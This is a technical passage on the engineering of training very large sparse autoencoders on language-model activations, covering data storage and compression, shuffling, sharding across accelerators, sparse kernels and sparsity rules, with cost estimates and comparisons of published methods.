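Training an autoencoder on saved activations needs fast disks. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 59 MB. DeepMind's hardware could process a batch in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, and at that speed a training job would read 1.3 GB per second. This is consistent with Lieberum and colleagues, who say a single autoencoder requires more than 1 GiB per second. They often trained several autoencoders on the same activations, with different sparsity settings, and the load would have multiplied if each job had read the disk separately.

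DeepMind's solution was to read the data once and share it:

1. The activations sit on hard drives as raw bytes, in files of 10 to 20 GiB called shards.
2. Several servers read the data for each site, and each is responsible for one continuous slice of it.
3. Each server holds a number of batches in memory and keeps replacing the oldest with new ones.
4. The training jobs request batches from the servers and never read the disk themselves.

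The jobs run at different speeds, because some autoencoders are wider and some jobs crash or lose their machines to other work. Each job records the batches it has processed. If it falls behind, the servers can go through the dataset again and supply the batches it missed. As a result, two autoencoders meant to differ only in sparsity may also have seen different data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback. The difference in data probably has little effect on average scores, but it makes it harder to attribute a difference between two individual latents to the sparsity setting.

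Very wide autoencoders are easier to supply with activations, because computation per activation grows with width while each activation stays the same size. On 512 accelerators, the running example would take about 90 hours with dense training and read only 2 GB per second in total. Kernels that made training six times faster would raise the read rate to 12 GB per second.

### Store fewer bits

Many teams halve the size of the cache by storing activations as 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers. This loses no precision if the subject model already computes in the same 16-bit format. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes using the 16-bit format bfloat16 for all activations and computations. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a bfloat16 cache of a billion tokens from Qwen3.5-9B, which works out at about 8 TB.

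*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested stronger compression. Yeung saved GPT-2 small's activations on 20 million tokens, made compressed copies, and trained a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 latents on each. The main measure was how many latents from the original run had a close match in the new run, defined as a correlation above 0.9 between their values on the same tokens.

Changing one in a million of the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount removed 30% of the matches. Because training was this sensitive, Yeung compared each method's effect with a baseline in which only the random seed changed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

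| Training data | Bytes per token | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same seed | 3,072 | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 59% |
| 8-bit, plain | 772 | 47% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 38% |
| 32-bit, new seed | 3,072 | 23% |
| 4-bit, plain | 388 | 16% |

Plain 4-bit storage fails because it sets the spacing between possible values by the largest number in the activation, and a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. If the largest number is 70, the spacing is 10, and every number between −5 and 5 becomes zero. On a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, plain 4-bit storage left only 3% of latents with a match at one layer and 1% at another, compared with 16% and 18% for a new seed. Standardising each dimension first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts the dimensions on a similar scale and takes no extra space per token.

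Draye and colleagues used 8-bit numbers and general-purpose compression to shrink their cache by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Yeung's plain 8-bit storage changed the activations by less than 3%. The two error measures may not be identical, but Draye and colleagues used one scaling factor per layer and Yeung used one per token, which would explain much of the gap.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor check on the effects of compressing activations. In Yeung's experiments, unexplained variance stayed between 13.55% and 13.61% for every compression method that beat a new random seed, even as the share of matched latents fell from about 60% to 38%.

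Standardised 4-bit storage would cut the running example from 655 TB to 164 TB. But Yeung counted only latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand. With k = 32, the average latent in the running example is active on about one token in 520,000, and nobody has shown that such rare latents survive 4-bit storage. The speed gain over 32-bit storage was also at most 9%, so a team with enough disk space has little reason to go below 16 bits.

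### Store fewer tokens

Another way to save space is to store fewer activations and train on each several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* reports that autoencoder quality rises quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levels off. Beyond that point, repeating stored activations worked almost as well as using fresh ones. This reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality, across several language models and three types of autoencoder.

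Yeung's smaller-scale results suggest the same thing. In the same disk space, standardised 4-bit storage held four times as much text as 16-bit storage, but dictionaries trained on the two sets agreed about equally well with a reference dictionary.

This saving is riskier for a very wide dictionary. A 64-fold reduction would leave the running example with 625 million distinct tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would more likely than not be missing, and repeating the data wouldn't add it. Scores that average over many latents or test common concepts would hardly change as a result.

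### Mix the tokens

Activations from the same document tend to be similar. If a program reads documents of 1,024 tokens in order, a batch of 4,096 activations covers only four documents. Each update then pulls the dictionary towards the subjects of a different set of four documents.

A complete shuffle of 100 TiB would require moving activations between thousands of files. DeepMind instead shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. For Gemma 2 9B, each bucket takes up about 14 GB and fits in memory. With documents of 1,024 tokens, a bucket mixes nearly a thousand documents, and each document contributes about four tokens to a typical batch.

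Some evidence suggests that shuffling at this scale matters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also from DeepMind, reports that shuffling a buffer of a million activations was important for Pythia-2.8B with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Earlier work on a one-layer model with 128-token sequences had found otherwise. Sequence length plausibly explains the difference, since longer sequences put more related tokens next to each other, but the two experiments also used different models.

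It is unknown whether a complete shuffle would be better still. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that it would not improve results significantly, but they had not checked systematically and invited others to do so. McDougall and colleagues kept the same method for Gemma Scope 2. Rare latents would probably gain the most from a complete shuffle. If a concept appears in only one document, all its occurrences fall in the same bucket, so its latent is trained in a burst of about 250 batches and then not again for a long time.

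Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, so a batch of 131,072 activations came from at least 2,048 different texts even before shuffling. But no activation can reflect anything more than 63 tokens back, so a dictionary trained this way can't learn features that depend on longer context, such as the topic of an earlier chapter.

### Scale the activations and remove special tokens

The length of the activation vectors affects the balance between accuracy and sparsity. If every activation becomes ten times longer, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the L1 penalty tenfold, while a penalty on the number of active latents stays the same. A penalty constant tuned on one layer can therefore be badly wrong for another, where activations may be orders of magnitude longer.

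Lieberum and colleagues handled this by dividing all activations from a site by one fixed number, so that their average squared length was 1. After training, they built this factor into the autoencoder's weights so that other people could use the autoencoder on raw activations. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, instead recommends scaling to an average length of √d and letting the decoder's offset learn the mean. The two conventions differ by little more than a constant factor, but this difference makes penalty constants from one unusable with the other.

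Scaling all activations by a fixed factor leaves longer ones with more influence on the loss. Gao and colleagues instead scaled each activation separately, subtracting the mean of its d numbers and then dividing the result by its length, so all tokens count about equally. This matters most for the first token of a text. At most layers of GPT-2 small, its activation is more than ten times as long as those of later tokens, because the model directs attention to it when no other token is relevant. If the first of 64 tokens is ten times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 100/163, or 61%, of the total squared length. With separate scaling, its share falls to 1/64.

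DeepMind also left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and the padding that fills short sequences. *Llama Scope* describes excluding the start and end markers too. The start marker has no text before it, so its activation is the same in every document, and repeated copies add no new information for training the autoencoder.

### When a few huge activations dominate

Removing the start marker is not always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they examined. A few tokens with huge values in a few dimensions cause this, and they can also contribute to dead latents. Leaving out the first position reduced that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

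Such a direction makes an autoencoder look better than it is. Let w be the direction's share of the variance. The autoencoder reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all its error lies in the remaining 1 − w. The unexplained share of that remainder is then

$$\text{error outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

If w is 0.9, a reported error of 1% means an error of 10% outside the main direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

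The direction also distorts what the autoencoder learns. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so many different combinations of latents can reconstruct the same direction, and each training run learns a different one. Only about 1% of latents were part of these combinations, but removing one of them often badly damaged the model's predictions, which made them look important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. On tokens with huge activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the autoencoders for three of the models belonged to these combinations.

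Delisle and Tan fix this by finding the direction before training, subtracting it from every activation, training on what is left, and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then had a match in another run, up from between 4% and 39.5%. The error outside the direction fell by up to 34%, and the reconstructions disrupted the language model up to 44% less. Part of the gain came from carrying one extra number per token, but most of it remained when the autoencoder used one fewer active latent to compensate.

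A cruder remedy is to discard activations of extreme length. Qwen-Scope, which presents a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, does this but does not give its cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, each of which removed only about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested. With those activations removed, the error outside the main direction fell from between 92 and 220 times the reported error to about 1.03 times.

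Most of the older public dictionaries are less affected. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the typical error outside the direction was 2% to 5% higher than the reported error. OpenAI's separate scaling explains its good result. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio of the two errors was 1.03 on scaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the direction was typically about twice the reported error.

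Delisle and Tan's autoencoders were small, with four latents per dimension and 5 million tokens of training data, so it is uncertain how much the remedy would help a dictionary of millions of latents. It also leaves most of the disagreement between runs in place. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in another run, with or without the remedy. Still, measuring w takes one pass over a sample of 50,000 activations, which is almost no compute compared with a large training run.

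## Split the autoencoder across accelerators and cut the arithmetic

An autoencoder the size of the running example doesn't fit on one accelerator, so a team has to divide it among a hundred or more. The team can then make training several times faster by skipping the arithmetic for inactive latents. OpenAI did both, and Gao and colleagues write that their largest runs would not have been feasible otherwise.

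### What has to fit in memory

Training stores four numbers for every parameter: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each update. At four bytes each, they take up 16 bytes per parameter. Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of the weights, which adds four more bytes.

The other large item in memory is the pre-activations, the values that the encoder computes for all n latents on every token before TopK discards most of them. The space they take depends on the batch size, the number of tokens that the autoencoder processes between updates. OpenAI used a batch size of 131,072 tokens for most of its experiments.

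| Item | Formula | Total | Per accelerator, 512 ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam state | 2nd × 16 bytes | 4.4 TB | 8.6 GB |
| Pre-activations, 16-bit | n × 131,072 × 2 bytes | 4.4 TB | 8.6 GB |
| Averaged weights | 2nd × 4 bytes | 1.1 TB | 2.1 GB |
| Input activations, 16-bit | d × 131,072 × 2 bytes | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB (each needs all) |

The weights and pre-activations take equal space in the example only because of its round numbers. A wider dictionary increases both, while a larger batch increases only the pre-activations. A team short of memory can process the batch in pieces and add up the gradients before each update.

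The total per accelerator is about 21 GB, and many current accelerators have 80 GB. By this count, 128 of them would barely hold everything. OpenAI split its largest autoencoder 512 ways, perhaps because GPT-4's residual stream has more dimensions than the example assumes, because intermediate results took up more memory, or to finish sooner.

### Divide the tokens or divide the latents

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many accelerators. Each holds a complete copy of the autoencoder and processes its own share of the batch. The accelerators then average their gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, and all make the same update. This speeds up training, but it doesn't work when a single copy needs 4.4 TB, which is more than one accelerator can hold.

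Tensor sharding divides the weight matrices instead. OpenAI and DeepMind both used the scheme from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large language models. In the running example, each of 512 accelerators would hold 32,768 latents, with their encoder rows and decoder columns. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Every accelerator receives the whole batch of activations.
2. Each one computes the pre-activations of its own latents.
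3. The accelerators compare their largest values to find the top k latents on each token.
4. Each one multiplies its surviving latents by their decoder columns, which gives a partial reconstruction.
5. An all-reduce adds up the partial reconstructions, so that every accelerator has the full reconstruction and its error.
6. Each one computes the gradients for its own rows and columns and updates them.

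The accelerators don't need to exchange any gradients except the small one for the offset $b_{pre}$. They mainly exchange reconstructions, which contain $Bd$ numbers for a batch of $B$ tokens. Data parallelism would need to exchange $2nd$ gradients instead, which is $2n/B$ times as many numbers, or 256 times as many in the running example. Tensor sharding also suits an autoencoder better than a language model, which needs this kind of exchange at every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass.

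A team can also combine the two methods by running several sharded copies of the autoencoder, each on different tokens, and averaging the gradients across copies. Gao and colleagues describe using both.

Language-model developers commonly use two other methods, but Gao and colleagues found that neither applies to such a shallow network. One of them, pipeline parallelism, puts successive layers on different accelerators and passes small batches from one to the next. An autoencoder has only two layers, so the pipeline would have two stages, each with 2.2 TB of weights, gradients and Adam state.

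The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores a slice of every layer on each accelerator. Just before a layer runs, each accelerator collects the rest of that layer's weights from the others, then discards them afterwards. This works for a deep network because each layer is a small part of the whole, and the next layer's weights can arrive while the current layer is computing. But in the running example, the encoder alone takes 275 GB at 16 bits, so an 80 GB accelerator cannot hold the collected layer.

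Because an autoencoder has few layers, there is also little computation to run while data is in transit. OpenAI got a small improvement by running other computation while copying data from the host machines and exchanging encoder gradients between replicas of the autoencoder.

### Find the top k across many accelerators

TopK needs an extra exchange because an accelerator cannot determine from its own latents alone which are among the k largest overall. To be safe, each accelerator sends its own k largest values for each token, since the overall top k could all be on one accelerator. An all-gather gives every accelerator the full set of candidates. Each then finds the k-th largest value for the token and sets any of its own latents below that value to zero.

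With k = 32 and 512 accelerators, this requires gathering 16,384 candidates per token to choose 32. For a whole batch, the values alone come to 4.3 GB, twice the size of the reconstructions. OpenAI reduced the traffic by limiting each accelerator to a capacity factor of 2. In mixture-of-experts models, a capacity factor of 2 means that each expert accepts at most twice its average load.

With eight accelerators, each holds on average 4 of a token's top 32 latents, so a capacity factor of 2 lets it submit 8. This cuts the total from 256 candidates per token to 64. Occasionally one accelerator holds more than 8 of the true top 32, and latents with smaller activations on other accelerators replace the excess. If the top latents are distributed randomly across accelerators, about one in 200 of them is lost this way.

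With 512 accelerators, the average is only one sixteenth of a latent per token per accelerator, so the limit must be at least one candidate per token or apply to many tokens together. A limit of one candidate per token would shrink the exchange to 134 MB but miss about 3% of the correct latents, while a limit of two would miss fewer than 0.1%. These miss rates could be higher in practice if latents that tend to be active together sit on the same accelerator. Gao and colleagues thought further savings were possible, but only by modifying NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

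ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders avoid the problem because whether a latent is active depends only on its own value and threshold. Each accelerator can therefore determine which of its latents are active without comparing them with latents on other accelerators.

### Why the batches are large

Earlier projects typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues chose 131,072 because some of the work in each update is the same however many tokens the batch contains. This is mainly reading and writing the weights and Adam state of all 275 billion parameters.

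The table shows the estimated time for one step of the running example on 512 accelerators. The estimates use the earlier speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second and assume that each accelerator can move 3 TB per second to and from its own memory and 50 GB per second over the network.

| Part of the step | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 5.5 ms | 176 ms |
| Other five matrix products, dense | 27 ms | 880 ms |
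| Optimiser update | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| All-reduce of the reconstructions | 2.7 ms | 86 ms |

The update takes almost as long as the encoder's forward pass with the small batch, but adds little time with the large one. Every exchange between accelerators also has a fixed delay, which the estimate leaves out, and small batches would add that delay 32 times as often. Gao and colleagues found that batch size barely affects the error at convergence if the other settings suit it, so the larger batch does little harm to quality.

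### DeepMind's choice for smaller dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues trained much smaller autoencoders and needed far fewer chips. They trained most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries on 8 of Google's TPUv3 chips, and some, including most of the widest, on 4 or 16 of the newer TPUv5p chips. A dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 2 9B needs about 120 GB for weights, gradients and Adam state, so tensor sharding is still useful, though on a smaller scale than OpenAI's.

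For dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, they used as much data parallelism as possible. A training step for an autoencoder this small takes less time than copying the activations from the host machine to the chips. Data parallelism reduces that copying because each of the eight chips needs only 7 MB of the batch, rather than the full 59 MB required with tensor sharding.

Lieberum and colleagues used as much tensor sharding as possible for all wider dictionaries. Training steps take longer at these widths, so the copying matters less, but data parallelism has to exchange more gradients. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the ratio $2n/B$ is 8 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 64 for one of 131,072. Tensor sharding also gives each chip a larger batch, so the chip does more arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory. They recommend using just enough data parallelism to make the copying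 slightly faster than the training step.

At 45 milliseconds per batch for 131,072 latents, they report, eight TPUv3 chips ran at about 50.8% of their peak speed. This is easy to check with the 12*nd* rule, since the peak speed of a TPUv3 chip is 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second. If the dictionary was for Gemma 2 9B, with d = 3,584, then

$$\frac{12 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \times 4{,}096}{0.045 \times 8 \times 1.23 \times 10^{14}} \approx 0.52$$

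The small difference could come from rounding the 45 milliseconds. The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would give only 34%, so the figure almost certainly refers to the larger model.

Half of the peak speed is a good result, but the calculation counts all six matrix products as useful work, and most of that arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Utilisation was below 10% if we count only the operations that affect the result. A program that skips the zeros could have much lower utilisation on the same hardware and still finish sooner, so utilisation is a poor way to compare training programs that treat sparsity differently.

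### Six matrix products, five of them avoidable

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. OpenAI wrote its own kernels to avoid multiplying by the zeros. The table lists the six products in a training step, with the operations each needs per token.

| Product | What it computes | Dense | With k active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | Pre-activations of all latents | 2nd | 2nd |
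| Decoder forward | The reconstruction | 2nd | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | How the error depends on each latent | 2nd | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder columns | 2nd | 2kd |
| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder rows | 2nd | 2kd |
| Offset gradient | Changes to $b_{pre}$ through the encoder | 2nd | 2nd/B |

In the toy autoencoder from the beginning, only latent 3 was active, with the value 5, so the decoder needs to read only column 3 and multiply it by 5. If the reconstruction is wrong, only column 3 of the decoder has a nonzero gradient, because the other columns contributed nothing. Latents 1, 2 and 4 are at zero and receive no gradient, so the program can skip them when it computes the latent gradient, and only row 3 of the encoder changes.

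OpenAI computed four of these products with two kernels. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and is used for the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for both weight matrices. The other computes only selected entries of the product of two dense matrices, which is all the latent gradient requires.

All tokens share the same offset $b_{pre}$, so only the sum of its gradients over the batch matters. The program can add up the pre-activation gradients of all the tokens, then multiply the total by the encoder weights once, instead of multiplying separately for every token.

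The saving in arithmetic is therefore

$$\frac{12nd}{2nd + 8kd + 2nd/B} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/n + 1/B}$$

In the running example with k = 32, each sparse product takes about half a million operations per token, compared with 275 billion for a dense one. The encoder's forward pass is the only dense product left, so the total arithmetic falls by a factor of 5.9999, which is why Gao and colleagues put the theoretical limit at six. They confirmed that in practice this pass accounts for much of the compute, while the pre-activations take up much of the memory.

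At best, the kernels would reduce the autoencoder's share of the running example from 46,000 accelerator-hours to about 7,700, or from $115,000 to $19,000. Running the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter subject model would then take half as much compute as training the autoencoder, up from a twelfth with dense training.

### Memory and network traffic

The time for a whole step doesn't fall by quite as much as the arithmetic, because the accelerators still have to exchange the reconstructions. In the estimate above for the large batch, dense training takes about 1,150 milliseconds per step and sparse training about 270, a factor of 4.3. The all-reduce is a small part of the dense step but would take up almost a third of the sparse one.

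One remedy, from *Cross-Layer TopK*, is to give each GPU a share of the latents in the encoder but a share of the dimensions in the decoder, so that the GPUs exchange only the active latents. In the running example, the active latents for a batch would take up about 25 MB, compared with 2.1 GB for the reconstructions. In the paper, this split and a sparse kernel together made training steps 2.9 times faster for a multi-layer relative of the autoencoder on 128 GPUs.

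Gao and colleagues also report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale. Skipping zeros explains a factor of at most six, so the rest probably comes from memory. A naive program stores the latents after TopK, and their gradients, as full-width arrays that are almost entirely zeros. Each array would be as large as the pre-activations, so together they would add 8.8 TB to the running example and take time to write and read back.

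OpenAI's program also stored the decoder matrix transposed, so that each latent's direction sits in one continuous block of memory. The standard layout puts all latents' values for one dimension next to each other. On an accelerator with 32,768 latents, successive numbers in a single latent's direction would then be 64 kilobytes apart, and reading the direction would take thousands of separate memory accesses.

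Many smaller kernels in OpenAI's program combine several operations into one, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) extends this slightly by computing the squared error inside the decoder kernel. With 65,536 latents, a step took 9.92 milliseconds, compared with 10.48 for OpenAI's released kernels, and used the same amount of memory. This 5% gain is hard to extrapolate because the test used batches of only 64 tokens, so most of the time probably went into updating the 302 million parameters.

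### Send each activation to one small dictionary

After these savings, the encoder is the obvious target for further cuts. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) adapted the mixture-of-experts design that both Anthropic and OpenAI had suggested. A Switch autoencoder divides its latents among N smaller autoencoders, called experts. For each activation, a small network called the router computes a probability for every expert, and only the expert with the highest probability runs.

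The encoder then computes n/N pre-activations per token instead of n. With 64 experts, the running example would need 262,144 pre-activations per token instead of 16.8 million, and the arithmetic would fall by a factor of 64. The router adds N × d weights, which is negligible.

One difficulty in training a router is that choosing the most probable expert is all-or-nothing. A slight change to the router usually doesn't change the output, so the router gets no gradient. Mudide and colleagues therefore multiply the expert's output by the probability the router assigns to that expert, which makes the reconstruction depend smoothly on the router's weights.

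The other difficulty is that the router may send nearly everything to a few experts, leaving the rest idle. To discourage this, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of activations that go to expert i, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With two experts and an even split, the sum is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If both the shares and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it rises to 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64.

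Mudide and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens each. With k = 32, Switch autoencoders often reached the same error as TopK ones with about a tenth of the compute. When each expert was as wide as the TopK autoencoder, the Switch autoencoder used about the same compute per token but had more latents in total, and its error was lower at every sparsity tested. The largest dictionary in that comparison had eight experts and 196,608 latents.

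With the same total number of latents, the Switch autoencoder was always worse than TopK, though usually better than older designs with an L1 penalty. This is likely because features don't divide neatly into groups that never occur together, so several experts have to learn the same ones. In the Switch autoencoders, 5% to 10% of decoder directions had a near-copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in the TopK autoencoders.

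On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, unexplained variance rose from 3.9% to 4.5%. The loss of quality in GPT-2's residual stream also looked tiny, but GPT-2's huge first-token activations probably inflate those scores. The loss was clearer at the MLP and attention outputs. For example, unexplained variance at the layer 8 MLP output rose from 21.8% to 26.7%.

Mudide and colleagues found that the quality gap at equal width narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and suggested that it might be imperceptible in very large runs. That is possible, but their dictionaries were about a hundredth as wide as OpenAI's. Routing may also make rare features harder to learn. If the router splits a rare concept's occurrences evenly between two experts, each has half as many examples to learn from. The experiments measured average error and the interpretability of random latents, and neither would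 show this.

The practical case for using this design in very large runs is still strong. If each expert sits on its own GPU, each activation goes to only one GPU and all k latents come from there, so no global TopK is needed. Mudide and colleagues therefore expected the design to be most useful on large clusters, but they did not test it on one.

### Share or shorten the encoder's rows

Building many latents from fewer detectors also reduces the encoder's arithmetic. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) arranges detectors in groups called heads, each with two sets. Within a head, every pair with one detector from each set defines a latent. The latent's value is the square root of the product of the two detectors' values if both are positive, and zero otherwise. With four detectors in each set,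 8 encoder rows produce 16 latents, which halves the computation in the encoder's forward pass.

On models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, this design reduced the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%. In most configurations, the latents were also at least as easy to explain automatically. However, a latent can be active only when both of its detectors are, so latents are no longer independent of one another. The program must still form every pair before choosing the top k, so the pre-activations use as much memory as before. The tests went up to 65,536 latents.

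*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) instead reduces the number of learned values in each latent's direction. Before training, a random mask picks a few dimensions for each latent, and the rest stay at zero. The encoder uses the same values as the decoder, so there is only one matrix to learn. With 7 of 2,048 dimensions per latent, the decoder has 293 times fewer learned values than a dense one.

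The main quality measure in these tests was the share of the language model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means no loss of performance, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activation to zero. All dictionaries in the table have 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, and use activations from layer 12.

| Dimensions per latent | Fewer decoder values | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
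|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 293× | 0.828 | 0.608 |
| 30 | 68× | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| 102 | 20× | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| 2,048 (dense) | 1× | 0.983 | 0.958 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest version keeps 84% of the dense dictionary's score, but on Llama-3.2-1B it keeps only 63%. Even the Qwen result is weaker than it looks because, as Gao and colleagues warn, setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that poor reconstructions can still score well by comparison. For the 7-dimension dictionary on Qwen, the error averaged 76% of the activation's length, against 49% for the dense one.

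Quality should drop somewhat in the residual stream, where single dimensions have no special meaning and a feature's direction usually involves most of them. If the direction is spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the best match using only 7 given dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.06. The autoencoder then has to combine several latents to represent one feature.

Mendoza-Smith also compared these dictionaries with dense ones that had the same number of learned decoder values and therefore far fewer latents. On Llama, a dense dictionary with 240 latents scored 0.767, better than a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 30 dimensions each. Most of that gap came from the encoder. When a slower, step-by-step search chose the active latents in both dictionaries, the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.007. But the search processed about 13,000 tokens per second, against 1.8 million for the encoder,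 so it is too slow to be practical for billions of tokens. A dictionary with 64 of its 240 latents active is hardly sparse, so the comparison shows which dictionary reconstructs better, not which is more useful to a researcher.

In a small test on Pythia-70M, two language models rated the latents' coherence from 1 to 5. Latents with 200 of 512 dimensions scored 3.72, about the same as dense latents (3.59), while those with 7 dimensions scored 2.83. A moderate mask may therefore be harmless, but it saves only a factor of 2.6. The widest dictionary in any of these tests had a thousandth as many latents as the running example.

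Applied to the running example, the three designs would save different things:

| Design | Learned weights | Encoder operations per token | Pre-activations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 275 billion | 2.7 × 10^11 | 16.8 million |
| Switch, 64 experts | 275 billion | 4.3 × 10^9 | 262,144 |
| Paired detectors, 4 × 4 | 206 billion | 1.4 × 10^11 | 16.8 million |
| Expander, 5% of dimensions | 6.9 billion | 1.4 × 10^10 | 16.8 million |

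With a 5% mask, the weights, gradients and Adam state of an Expander autoencoder would take about 110 GB and fit on two accelerators. But reading scattered dimensions is slower than ordinary matrix multiplication, so the speedup would be smaller than the table implies. The pre-activations for a full batch would still take 4.4 TB unless the program processed the batch in small pieces. The Switch design reduces the pre-activations to 69 GB, but a team would still need dozens of accelerators to store all 275 billion weights.

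## Set the sparsity rule and keep the optimiser stable

Training a sparse autoencoder requires a rule that keeps most latents at zero. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The leading rules give dictionaries of similar quality, so the choice between them depends largely on how many expensive training runs each needs to reach the target L0.

### Why the L1 penalty needs a sweep

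The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly. A team picks the constant λ, trains the autoencoder and finds out what L0 it gets. In April 2024, Anthropic published the results for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on two small models:

| Activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 |

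By interpolation, an L0 of 50 would need a λ of about 6.4 at the four-layer model's MLP but only 3.3 at its residual stream, even though Anthropic had scaled all activations to the same average length. L0 can also change at a fixed λ. Training half as many latents for twice as long sometimes lowered L0 by 30% while changing the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%. A λ tuned on cheap runs may therefore miss the target L0 on the large run, and in the running example each extra attempt would cost between $19,000 and $115,000.

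As the toy example showed, the penalty also makes active latents too small. Take a latent whose direction has length 1 and whose feature contributes an amount a to the activation. If the latent has the value z, its part of the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 5 gets a latent value of 4, a feature of strength 2 gets 1, and a feature of strength 1 disappears.

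Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by keeping the same latents active on each token and adjusting their values to minimise the error. The values tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders but did not change on average in TopK ones. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so shrinkage does not fully explain why ReLU does worse.

Another reason is that ReLU relies on the encoder's bias to remove false signals, but the bias also changes the true ones. The toy autoencoder with four latents worked because every feature had a strength of exactly 5. If the third feature has a strength of 6, its encoder row gives 30, the bias of −20 reduces that to 10, and the reconstruction is far too large. At a strength of 4, the latent is zero. A rule that removes small values and leaves large ones unchanged avoids this.

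### Three ways to remove small values

Let $p_i$ be the encoder's output for latent $i$ before any cut-off. In the formulas below, a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{TopK:}\quad z_i = p_i\,[\,p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this token}\,]$$

$$\text{BatchTopK:}\quad z_i = p_i\,[\,p_i \text{ is among the } Bk \text{ largest in a batch of } B \text{ tokens}\,]$$

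$$\text{JumpReLU:}\quad z_i = p_i\,[\,p_i > \theta_i\,]$$

The table applies each rule to a batch of two tokens and four latents, with k = 2 and JumpReLU thresholds of 3, 7, 3.5 and 0.8.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 9, 6, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| ReLU | 9, 6, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| TopK | 9, 6, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 9, 6, 4, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 9, 0, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

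TopK, which OpenAI took from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, gives the right L0 on the first run. The loss is just the squared error, with no λ to tune. However, a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues considered probably suboptimal. Finding the largest values also requires a partial sort. At DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used a faster approximate sort for the TopK runs in *Jumping Ahead* and got similar results.

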